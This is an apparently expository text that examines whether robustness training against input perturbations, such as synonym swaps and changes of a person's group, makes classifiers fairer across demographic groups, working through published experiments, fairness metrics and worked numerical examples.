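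This second result needs stronger assumptions, for instance that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. It also applies to an algorithm that searches for each perturbation in several steps, whereas Gupta and colleagues, who rely on it for *AdvSumm*, take a single FGSM step. The representation they perturb also changes during training, so the model can stretch or shrink it, and the guarantee for nearby populations does not directly apply.

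### Does it work in practice?

Yi and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers with two perturbation sets. The $\ell_\infty$ set limits the change to each coordinate separately. The $\ell_2$ set limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a large change to one coordinate leaves less for the others. They trained on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories), then tested on copies with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

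| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, unaltered | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR10, average of 15 corruptions | 57.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR10, Gaussian noise only | 34.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR10, fog only | 67.0 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR10, low contrast only | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet, unaltered | 74.0 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
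| ImageNet, average of 15 corruptions | 15.0 | 36.3 | 33.4 |

The average gains are large, and the largest on CIFAR10 were for noise, which most resembles the perturbations used in training. Accuracy fell under fog and contrast changes on CIFAR10, but not on ImageNet. Yi and colleagues suspect the reason is that these corruptions rescale the perturbations. As they increased the size of the training perturbations, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell, because accuracy on clean images was dropping.

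The language experiments are closer to what a summariser has to do, and the gains there were smaller. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on one kind of text and tested it on another. They moved between short expert film reviews and long amateur ones, and from telephone conversations to letters and face-to-face conversations. Adversarial training, which perturbed the model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), raised accuracy by between 1.1 and 2.0 percentage points in all four tests. Results were mixed on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adversarial training raised the correlation with the correct scores from 0.62 to as much as 0.68 when the model moved from headlines to other news text, but lowered it slightly when the model moved from video captions to image captions, from 0.84 to 0.83 or 0.84 depending on the perturbation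 set.

Robustness also carried over a little from pre-training. After adversarial pre-training on ImageNet and ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR10, a network scored about 70.7% on corrupted images, compared with 69.7% after ordinary pre-training. These tests support step 3 as a claim about average performance, but none of them compared groups of people.

The two other works that Gupta and colleagues cite for step 3 add less. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) sets out a general method for optimisation problems with uncertain data. An earlier survey, also called *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), describes problems where the data are uncertain but lie in a stated "uncertainty set". Adversarial training has the same form, with the perturbation set as the uncertainty set. The method guards against the changes its user puts into the set, so it covers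 a change of population only if the user includes one.

In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) study whether a model that withstands attacks on its training examples also withstands attacks on new examples from the same population. This is a narrower sense of generalisation than step 3 requires. Linear regression models and simple two-layer networks do generalise in this sense when there are many more examples than features. When features far outnumber examples, the loss under attack can fall to zero in training while the loss on new examples is no better than that of a model that ignores its input. A penalty on the weights fixes this in the linear case if only a few features matter. Xing and colleagues also prove that adversarial training makes a linear model less accurate on unaltered inputs, and that training against stronger attacks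 reduces this accuracy further.

### A stable loss can leave the gap where it was

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.05 in one group and 0.25 in another, and robustness ensures that small perturbations change neither by more than 0.01. The gap of 0.20 then stays between 0.18 and 0.22, so the model is very stable but still performs much worse on the second group.

This example assumes a limit of 0.01 within each group, which is stronger than the robustness condition, because the condition only limits the average change over all examples. If the second group makes up a tenth of the data, the average change can be 0.01 even when the change is 0.10 for that group and there is no change for anyone else.

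More recent theory deals with the gap directly. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate how large a group gap could become in any population within a given Wasserstein distance. For the $W_\infty$ version with distance $r$, they obtain

$$\text{worst gap}\;\le\;\text{present gap}+\frac{\Pr(\text{input lies within } r \text{ of the decision boundary})}{\min(p_0,\,p_1)}$$

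The decision boundary separates inputs that get a favourable decision from those that do not, so a small shift can change the decision only for people near it. $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the whole population in the two sets being compared. In the lending example from the first section, the equal-opportunity gap was 20 percentage points, and the smaller set, reliable borrowers in Group B, was 40 of the 200 applicants, a share of 0.2. If 1% of all applicants were near the boundary, a small shift could raise the gap by at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, to 25.

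The same calculation shows that the gap cannot fall below 15 points in this case. A model with hardly anyone near its boundary therefore has a predictable gap, but a large gap stays large. The bound is weakest for small minorities because their share is in the denominator.

Ehyaei and colleagues intend their method for auditing a gap or limiting it during training, and both uses require the developer to choose a fairness measure and have group labels. Under step 4, bias is supposed to fall without either. Their experiments also show why a single measured gap calls for some caution. They trained a classifier once, then measured its group gaps on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. On some of the eight datasets, such as one of home-equity credit applications, the measured gap varied widely even though the classifier stayed the same.

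### The same inputs can have different correct answers

The theorem by Yi and colleagues covers shifts in the inputs only when the relation between each input and its correct label stays fixed. Suppose a large employer closes in a town where a lender does business. People fill in the same application forms as before, but the employer's former workers are now less likely to repay. The distribution of inputs has not moved, so its Wasserstein distance from the training data is zero, yet the model's loss rises. If most of those workers belonged to one demographic group, the gap between groups probably changes too.

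Wick and colleagues' simulations of prejudiced labels are the best case for treating bias as poor generalisation, but they have the same problem. Only the labels differed between training and test, so stability under input perturbations would help a model reproduce the prejudiced labels reliably on similar people, whereas a fair employer would want it not to reproduce them.

Ehyaei and colleagues do not remove this limit. They rule out changes to anyone's label or group, so every population they consider has the same proportion of, say, reliable borrowers in each group as the original data. They describe this as trusting the recorded labels and groups.

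### Nearby populations may not be the ones that matter

A different limit applies to Adragna and colleagues' toxic-comment experiment, because it changed the mixture of comments between training and test. Even a small change in mixture can produce a large $W_\infty$ distance. If two kinds of comment lie far apart, turning just 1% of one kind into the other requires moving those comments the whole distance between them, and $W_\infty$ is determined by the longest move. $W_2$ is less sensitive to such changes, but Yi and colleagues' theorem for it requires stability over a much larger region around each example.

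A change of identity can be a large move as well. Suppose a simple classifier gives each comment the score

$$s = 2c + g - 1$$

where $c$ measures hostile content and $g$ is 1 if the comment contains an identity word, such as "gay", and 0 if it does not. The classifier flags a comment as toxic if $s$ is above zero. A fairly mild comment with $c=0.3$ that contains the word gets a score of 0.6. If each feature can change by up to 0.1, the score can move by at most $2\times0.1+1\times0.1=0.3$, so the decision is safe from every perturbation in the set. Removing the identity word lowers the score by 1, to −0.4, and the comment is no longer toxic. The classifier is robust and its decision still depends on the identity word.

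A larger perturbation set does not solve this by itself. If each feature could change by 1, the set would include removing the identity word, but also turning a friendly comment into a hostile one, which a useful classifier should not ignore. The developer would have to allow large changes to $g$ and only small ones to $c$, and so would need to know in advance which feature to protect.

How near is near enough for the theorem to be informative? Take inputs with 100 coordinates, a diameter $D$ of 1 and a radius $r$ of 0.5. The exponent is $2\times1/0.25+1=9$, and

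$$(2\times100)^9\approx5.1\times10^{20}$$

Multiplying by $\log 2$ gives about $3.5\times10^{20}$. With fewer training examples than that, the sampling term alone is larger than $M$, which the loss can never exceed, so the bound adds no information. Reducing the sampling term to a tenth of $M$ would take a hundred times as many examples, while ImageNet has just over a million.

This is partly because the proof is loose. If the diameter is 1, no two inputs differ by more than 1 in any coordinate, so the robustness condition with $2r=1$ already requires nearly the same loss across all the data. Confirming that should not take $10^{20}$ examples. Shrinking the radius makes the bound far worse. At $r=0.1$, the exponent is 201 and the number of examples exceeds $10^{462}$. Enlarging the radius reduces the number of cells but requires the model to withstand much bigger perturbations, so $\epsilon$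 tends to grow.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become vacuous when $r$ is large and cannot be applied to data far from the training distribution. Their example is a model trained on photographs and tested on cartoons of the same objects, where most pixels differ. The theorem helps explain why robustness might help under small shifts, but experiments are needed to support step 3 in any real dataset.

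### A useless model can pass

The useless model from the first section, which gives every input the same output, meets Yi and colleagues' condition with $\epsilon=0$, as long as the perturbations leave the correct answers unchanged. The theorem then guarantees that the model will do about as badly elsewhere as it did in training. It limits the difference between the two losses, which can be small even when both are high.

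Such a model satisfies equalised odds, but its overall error rates can still differ between groups. In the earlier example, a lender that approved everyone would be wrong about 40% of Group A and 60% of Group B.

Adversarial training normally avoids this outcome because it also lowers the training loss. But Xing and colleagues prove that in linear regression, once the attack is strong enough, the best model under attack has all its weights at zero and so makes the same prediction for everyone. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that a non-constant classifier can always meet their limit on the worst-case gap, however strict. But that classifier might make the same prediction for all but a few inputs, and their proof does not guarantee that it will be accurate.

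### Robustness can strengthen a shortcut

Robustness might leave bias unchanged. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can also make models rely more on spurious features and less on the core features that determine the correct answer.

They start with a linear model that predicts $y$ from the features $x$ with weights $\theta$. For such a model, one can write down the worst attack exactly:

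$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\right)^2=\left(\left|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle\right|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\right)^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size limit on the attack. The attack adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ to the size of every error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_*$. The formula for $\|\theta\|_*$ depends on how the attack's size is measured. Suppose, for simplicity, that a spurious feature almost always has the same value as the core feature in the training data. The model then makes nearly the same predictions in training whether it puts all its weight on the core feature or splits it evenly between the two.

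| Limit on the attack | $\|\theta\|_*$ is | Weights (1, 0), core only | Weights (0.5, 0.5), split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$: sum of the changes | the largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$: root of the summed squares | the root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$: largest single change | the sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, using the spurious feature makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide a limited perturbation among more features. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so splitting the weight between features doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 has the same effect, and switching to it entirely lowers $\|\theta\|_*$ from 1 to 0.33. Moayeri and colleagues found in simulations that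 $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training increased reliance on spurious features, while $\ell_\infty$ training did so only when those features had the larger scale.

They then tested twenty image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with an $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbations and ten with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. In one test, the background behind an object came either from another picture of the same category or from a random picture. With a random background, an ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the most strongly $\ell_2$-trained network of the same design lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy points than the ordinary ones.

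The bird-photograph task that Sagawa and colleagues used is closer to a test of group gaps. Most training photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and a minority show the reverse. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained only a new final layer for this task. The accuracy gap between majority and minority was larger than with ordinary training for all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. These are groups of birds, but the mechanism is the one described in step 1 as the cause of unfairness to people.

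This need not contradict Yi and colleagues. Noise and blur damage the object and the background alike, so relying on the background does a model little harm on such pictures. Moayeri and colleagues make the same distinction. Their adversarially trained models did about as well on corrupted ImageNet pictures as their accuracy on clean pictures would predict. They did worse than predicted on photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and angles. The results on corruption still conflict, though, because accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures more than doubled in Yi and colleagues' experiment. The networks and training settings differed, and a gain that large may not be typical.

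The linear theory is limited by its assumption that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, as an object and its background are. A person's dialect is expressed in the same words that carry the meaning. Moayeri and colleagues also say their theory does not explain why $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wider networks.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, go some way towards explaining when the effect reverses. Instead of full adversarial training, they analyse a simpler procedure with two stages: train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data to mislead it, and train a second classifier on the result. Each example has a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious one, which agrees only in the majority of the training data. An earlier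 result that they build on gives the classifier's accuracy in each group:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{2\left(m_1+\tau^2m_2\right)}}\right)\right)$$

The plus sign is for the majority, where the two features agree, and the minus sign is for the minority, where they conflict. $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easy it is to distinguish the two values of the core feature and of the spurious feature, respectively. $\tau$ is the relative weight on the spurious feature, and erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. With $m_1=m_2=1$, a classifier that ignores the spurious feature ($\tau=0$) is right 84% of the time in both groups. At $\tau=0.5$, it is right 91% of the time in the majority and 67% in the minority. If the majority makes up 90% of the data, average accuracy rises to almost 89%, so a developer who looks only at the average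 will prefer the second classifier, despite its 24-point gap between groups.

Wang and colleagues find that when the spurious correlation is moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature in a wide range of cases. When the correlation is very strong, they help only if the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. Simulations with ordinary adversarial training agreed with the simplified analysis, but they used only artificial data. If the result carries over to text, the perturbations could often fail to help toxicity classifiers, because spotting the word "gay" is easier than judging whether a comment is hostile.

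## Does training against synonym swaps make text classifiers fairer?

The most direct test on text is *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained classifiers to withstand synonym swaps, such as "film" for "movie", and then measured the gaps between demographic groups. The gaps shrank a great deal for classifiers that detect toxic comments, but very little for those that identify people's occupations. The improvement on toxic comments is hard to interpret, because a classifier can also shrink these gaps by flagging fewer comments of every kind.

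### Guaranteeing that synonyms make no difference

Jia et al. (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that synonym swaps can turn a typical film review into about $10^{31}$ versions. That is too many to test, so researchers instead try to prove that a classifier labels a text correctly under every permitted combination of swaps. If they can, the classifier is certifiably robust on that text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the proof succeeds.

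Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which works as follows:

1. For each word, list the permitted replacements. They allowed up to eight words with similar meanings, leaving out any that made the sentence much less natural.
2. Find the smallest and largest value that each number in the word vector takes across the permitted replacements. These limits form a box around the word.
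3. Carry the limits through the network one layer at a time. If $a$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and $b$ between −0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-b$ must lie between 0.1 and 1.1.
4. At the last layer, read off an upper limit $u$ on the loss under any combination of swaps.

Training then minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss $f$ and this upper limit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{z} \left[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u(z,\theta)\right]$$

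Here $z$ is a training example with its label, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on robustness. Adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation and may miss the worst one, whereas IBP computes an upper bound on the worst loss, which covers every allowed perturbation. Ordinary models classified only 8% of film reviews correctly when an attacker chose the synonyms. Adding randomly reworded reviews to the training data raised accuracy to 35%, and IBP raised it to 75%.

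The second method, SAFER, comes from Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*. It replaces every word at random with one from a pool of up to 100 related words, repeats this many times, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the new word brings its own pool. When the two pools share 95 of their 100 words, the swap can move the vote by at most 5 percentage points. For a whole text $X$, the largest possible shift is

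$$q_X = 1-\prod_{i} q_{x_i}$$

where $q_{x_i}$ is the smallest overlap between word $x_i$'s pool and that of any of its synonyms. The proof succeeds if the correct label's lead in the vote is more than $2q_X$, because an attack could take up to $q_X$ from the correct label and add as much to its rival. Suppose the vote is 95% to 5%, a lead of 0.90. With ten replaceable words that each have an overlap of 0.95, $2q_X$ is 0.80 and the proof succeeds. With twelve such words it is 0.92 and the proof fails.

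SAFER uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with large models such as BERT. On film reviews, one attack cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20%, while SAFER gave BERT a certified accuracy of 87%. Larger synonym pools make the vote steadier but distort the text more. With a smaller network, raising the pool size from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88% to 68%.

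Neither method was designed with demographic groups in mind. In the synonym lists that Pruksachatkun and colleagues used, "girl" can become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". They still expected some benefit, because a model that relies less on individual words may also rely less on identity words. IBP might also help in another way, because its box for "girl" contains many points that belong to no listed synonym and might happen to include "boy".

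### The experiment

Pruksachatkun and colleagues used two datasets. Jigsaw Toxicity contains about 1.8 million online comments for training, and they compared comments that mention various genders and sexual orientations. Bias in Bios contains about 179,000 biographies for training a model to identify each person's occupation, and they compared women with men. They applied IBP to a convolutional neural network (CNN), a fairly small model that processes short runs of words, and SAFER to BERT.

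They also tried three debiasing methods on the CNN. Instance weighting reweights training examples to break the link between identity words and toxicity. HardDebias removes the gender direction from the word vectors. The third method was adversarial debiasing, which they call "adversarial training" in their tables.

They measured group gaps with the true positive equality difference (TPED) and the false positive equality difference (FPED):

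$$\text{TPED}=\sum_{z}\left|\text{TPR}_z-\text{TPR}_{\text{overall}}\right| \qquad \text{FPED}=\sum_{z}\left|\text{FPR}_z-\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}}\right|$$

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and $z$ runs over the groups. In the lending example from the first section, the true-positive rates were 80% and 60%, and the overall rate was 72%, so TPED is 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. The false-positive rates were 30% and 20%, with 24% overall, so FPED is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The equalised-odds score is the sum of TPED and FPED, here 0.30. A score of zero means that every group has the same rates. Each additional group adds terms to the sum, so scores from datasets with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

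The table gives the results on Jigsaw. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

| Model and training | AUC | FPED | TPED | Equalised-odds score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 | 0.270 |
| CNN, IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.934 |
| CNN, IBP with gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 | 0.912 |
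| CNN, instance weighting | 0.955 | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.505 | 0.214 |
| CNN, HardDebias | 0.951 | 0.221 | 0.304 | 0.525 | 0.404 |
| CNN, adversarial debiasing | 0.955 | 0.198 | 0.293 | 0.491 | 0.644 |
| CNN, IBP and instance weighting | 0.889 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.165 | 0.942 |
| CNN, IBP and HardDebias | 0.923 | 0.169 | 0.290 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| CNN, IBP and adversarial debiasing | 0.920 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 0.473 | 0.901 |
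| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 | 0.950 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 | 0.967 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 | 0.917 |

IBP cut the equalised-odds score by almost two thirds and SAFER cut it by about half, while the three debiasing methods hardly changed it. This is the strongest result in favour of step 4, because neither IBP nor SAFER uses information about which groups to protect.

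However, the table does not show that more robust models are generally fairer. Ordinary BERT had a certified accuracy of 0.950 and the worst equalised-odds score. Adding HardDebias to IBP left certified accuracy at 0.890, but most of the fairness gain disappeared. If robustness itself were closing the gaps, we would expect both models to be much fairer.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues used only TPED on the Bias in Bios dataset, because the main concern was whether people of each gender get matched to the right jobs.

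| Training | TPED, CNN with IBP | TPED, BERT with SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.131 | 0.148 |
| Synonym swaps | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Synonym swaps and gender pairs | 0.104 | 0.097 |

In Pruksachatkun and colleagues' experiments, training against synonym swaps alone did little to reduce bias. They write that IBP beat the debiasing methods on both datasets, but on Bias in Bios all three debiasing methods had smaller gaps (0.106 to 0.118) than IBP alone. The gap fell clearly only when the researchers added pairs such as "he" and "she" to the permitted swaps, which amounts to specifying which bias to remove. The next section covers that method.

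Gender pairs had the opposite effect on Jigsaw. Adding them made both robust models score worse on fairness, though still better than after ordinary training. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs cover only male and female words, while the score also counts comments about gay, bisexual, transgender and non-binary people. That may be right, but AUC also rose for both models, and nearly all of the change under IBP came from FPED. The same pattern could appear if the pairs made the models flag more comments.

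### Did gender words matter less?

To see why the gaps had shrunk, the researchers used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by removing words and recording how the output changes. They applied it to comments that the ordinary model had wrongly called toxic but the robust model had classified correctly. Across 488 comments, gender words appeared among the five most important words 37 times for the ordinary CNN and 23 times for the CNN with IBP. Across 182 comments, the count for BERT fell from 69 to 37 with SAFER.

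They also found a lower count on Bias in Bios, using 500 biographies and the top 50 words in each. It fell from 626 to 500 with IBP and to 429 with SAFER.

This supports the idea that robust models rely less on gender words, but the choice of comments favours that finding because it includes only errors the robust model corrected and leaves out any new ones it made. Gender words also explain only a small part of the CNN's improvement on Jigsaw. If they appeared 37 times in 488 comments, at least 92% of those comments had no gender word among the ordinary model's top five. Words for sexual orientation might account for more of the errors, but the count covered only gender.

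### Fairer flags or fewer flags?

Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a model with a true-positive rate of zero in every group would have a perfect TPED. A model that flags nothing, like the useless model from the first section, would also have a perfect FPED.

Consider an invented classifier that flags 4% of all harmless comments but 14% of harmless comments about gay people. It catches 70% of all toxic comments and 85% of those about gay people. Now suppose it becomes much more cautious:

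| | All comments | Comments about gay people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged, before | 4% | 14% | 0.10 |
| Harmless comments flagged, after | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.005 |
| Toxic comments caught, before | 70% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Toxic comments caught, after | 20% | 30% | 0.10 |

Both differences shrink, and the first almost vanishes, but harmless comments about gay people are still three and a half times as likely to be flagged as harmless comments in general. The classifier flags far fewer harmless comments, which benefits the people who post them. However, it also misses toxic comments that it used to catch, which harms the people they target, so this is partly a case of levelling down.

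IBP's results on Jigsaw look rather like this. An FPED of 0.005 means that every group's false-positive rate is within half a percentage point of the overall rate, which is easy to achieve if the overall rate is close to zero. IBP could also plausibly lead a classifier to flag few comments, because strong perturbations can push a model towards a constant answer, as the previous section showed, and the constant answer that is most often correct on this dataset is "harmless". Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, reports that only 8% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic. A model that flagged nothing would therefore have a certified accuracy of about 0.92, not far below the 0.934 that IBP reached.

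The IBP model did catch some toxic comments. Its TPED was 0.179, and it would have been zero if the true-positive rate had been zero for every group. If 8% of the test comments are toxic, a certified accuracy of 0.934 also means that the model caught at least 1.4 of the 8 toxic comments in every hundred, or about 18%. The real figure could be much higher. AUC does not show how many the model caught, because it depends only on how the model ranks comments, and a model can rank them well and still flag very few.

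Settling the question would require each group's true-positive and false-positive rates, and the share of comments each model flags. The most useful comparison would be between the IBP model and an ordinary CNN made more cautious, by raising the score at which the CNN flags a comment until it catches the same share of toxic comments as the IBP model. If the two models then had the same gaps between groups, robustness training would have done nothing for fairness beyond making the model more cautious.

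Surana found that two training methods made a toxicity classifier's ranking of comments fairer, but not its decisions about which ones to flag. He trained a smaller relative of BERT on 160,000 Jigsaw comments, using group DRO and reweighting, which gives rare groups more weight. One of his measures was the chance that a toxic comment with no identity word scores higher than a harmless comment about a given group. For comments about white people, it rose from 0.780 with ordinary training to 0.884 with reweighting and 0.866 with group DRO, and it also improved for the other seven groups. But when the model flagged every comment that scored above 0.5, its error rate was higher for comments about white people than for comments without identity words, by 20 percentage points after ordinary training, 22 after reweighting and 21 after group DRO. Both methods use group labels, so these results are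 not evidence about synonym swaps.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues' results call for caution for two more reasons. They chose the training settings with a score that rewarded small group gaps as well as robustness and performance, so group labels influenced the choice of settings, although the robustness methods themselves do not use them. They also give a single figure for each model and do not report how much it would vary if they repeated the training. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods for reducing group gaps, reports that fairness measures fluctuated more than accuracy during training on Jigsaw. A fall from 0.131 to 0.127 could easily be chance, though one from 0.508 to 0.184 is less likely to be.

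Robustness training also lowered task performance in 12 of the 14 runs and raised it only in the two that used SAFER on Jigsaw.

### Sentences just outside the test set

A certificate covers the test sentences and their synonym swaps. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether robustness extends to other sentences that people might just as easily have written. They took sentences from film reviews and used a language model to replace up to six words in each with others that sounded natural, even if the meaning changed. They then swapped one word in the new sentence for a synonym and checked whether the classifier's answer changed.

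A CNN trained with IBP had such a weak spot near 96.0% of the test sentences, an average of 1.3 word changes away. An ordinary CNN had one near 99.8%. A standard attack on the original sentences succeeded 62% of the time against the ordinary CNN but only 23% against the IBP-trained one. IBP therefore protected the test sentences much better than their neighbours.

The 96% figure overstates how poorly the robust CNN would perform in ordinary use, because it comes from a search for weak spots. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words at random, they found a weak spot for only 22% of sentences. Some of the changed answers may also have been correct, because human judges thought the synonym swap preserved the sentiment in only 71% of the weak-spot sentences, compared with 85% of the originals.

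Zhang and colleagues used the same idea to measure bias. For a pair of words $p$, such as "actor" and "actress", they averaged the change in the classifier's score $f$ over all the neighbouring sentences:

$$B_{p,k}=\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{Neighbour}_k}\left[f(x\oplus p)-f(x)\right]$$

Here $x\oplus p$ is the sentence after the swap, and $k$ is the number of words that may differ from the original. The researchers took 34 cases in which swapping a gender word changed the score by less than 0.005, so the classifier looked unbiased. From these they built about 2.3 million neighbouring sentences, on which the classifier was clearly biased in favour of the female word for most word pairs. For "actor" and "actress", the test set had only two suitable sentences, and the measured bias changed direction when the neighbouring sentences were included.

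A second classifier, trained on extra reviews with the genders swapped, showed less bias on the neighbouring sentences, so its improvement carried over to them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the bias of any IBP-trained model, so it is unclear whether the fairness gains on Jigsaw would hold on nearby comments. Their method can also count the effect of a word's second meaning as bias. For example, their classifier scored "straight" lower than "gay", apparently because reviewers use "straight to video" to dismiss bad films.

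### Evidence from later models

No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on a modern language model, and one likely reason is the limitations of the available methods. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP's limits widen exponentially with the number of layers, so for BERT they are too loose to prove anything. In its tests, SAFER lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%, a much larger drop than Ye and colleagues found.

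Some related work is consistent with the Jigsaw result. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) describes a robustness method that does not target any demographic group, and reports that the method showed less gender bias than BERT on two sets of toxic posts.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that a model can generalise better yet become less fair to people who mention their identity. They trained classifiers on posts that people had minimally edited to reverse the correct label, for instance from sexist to harmless, whereas synonym swaps should leave the label unchanged. On new posts containing gendered words, this training raised BERT's F1 score for detecting sexism (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.57 to 0.65, but it also raised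 the share of harmless posts flagged from 16% to 37%. Most of their other comparisons showed the same pattern. The exception was BERT on a set of test cases designed for hate speech, where false alarms fell from 24% to 8%.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, certify small transformers and report that training with synonym swaps raises a "fairness score". The score in that test is the share of sentences whose label provably stays the same when toxic words are swapped for one another, so it measures robustness and does not compare groups. The list of toxic words includes "gay", which the training places close to a vulgar term. If the model labels a comment toxic because of the vulgar term, a certificate covering that swap guarantees the same label when "gay" replaces it, so the model would be provably robust but biased.

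Li, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, compared four models of the BERT family. The most robust of them came only third for fairness, although the scores were close. They also prove when robustness does imply fairness. Let $v$ be a sentence, $v'$ the same sentence with a different identity, $y$ the correct label for both, and $D$ a measure of distance between predictions. If the model's error is at most $\epsilon$ on both sentences, then

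$$D(f(v),f(v'))\;\le\;D(f(v),y)+D(y,f(v'))\;\le\;2\epsilon$$

so the two predictions cannot be far apart. The proof needs the error to be small on $v'$ as well as on $v$, and robustness to synonyms ensures this only for rewordings of $v$. A model could recognise a surgeon from every rewording of a biography that uses "he", and still fail when the biography uses "she".

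## What happens when the perturbation is a change of the person's group?

Robustness to changes in a person's group is close to a definition of fairness. Training for it makes models react much less to the identities the developer lists. It helps only a little with identities left off the list, and error rates can still differ between groups.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues set out the underlying idea in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their principle, now called individual fairness, is that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar decisions:

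$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

Here $M(x)$ gives the probability of each possible decision about person $x$, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If $d$ is 0.1 for two borrowers, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this constraint a Lipschitz condition.

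Perturbation robustness also requires nearby inputs to get nearby outputs, but it usually measures nearness by the size of a numerical change. In individual fairness, the similarity measure $d$ has to express who deserves the same treatment, so the definition's moral judgment lies in the choice of $d$. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or civil rights organisation would typically propose $d$, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

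Dwork and colleagues also work out how large a demographic-parity gap individual fairness allows. If $d$ is never above 1, the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance people in one group would have to move for it to match the other. Suppose 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B have strong credit records, and $d$ is 0.5 between a strong and a weak record and 0 between equal records. Matching the groups means moving 20% of Group B by 0.5, so a lender could be individually fair and still have an approval rate 10 percentage points higher for Group A. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on $d$. Someone who thinks weak records reflect unequal access to resources could reduce the distance between the strongest members of each group, which they describe as one philosophy behind affirmative action.

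### An adversary that changes gender for free

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned individual fairness into a form of adversarial training. The developer first picks out sensitive directions, meaning directions in the input space that encode an attribute such as gender or race. The distance between two inputs then ignores any difference along them:

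$$d(x_1,x_2)^2=(x_1-x_2)^\top\,\Sigma\,(x_1-x_2)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ deletes the sensitive directions before measuring what is left. Sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR) trains the model on the worst population within a small distance of the training data:

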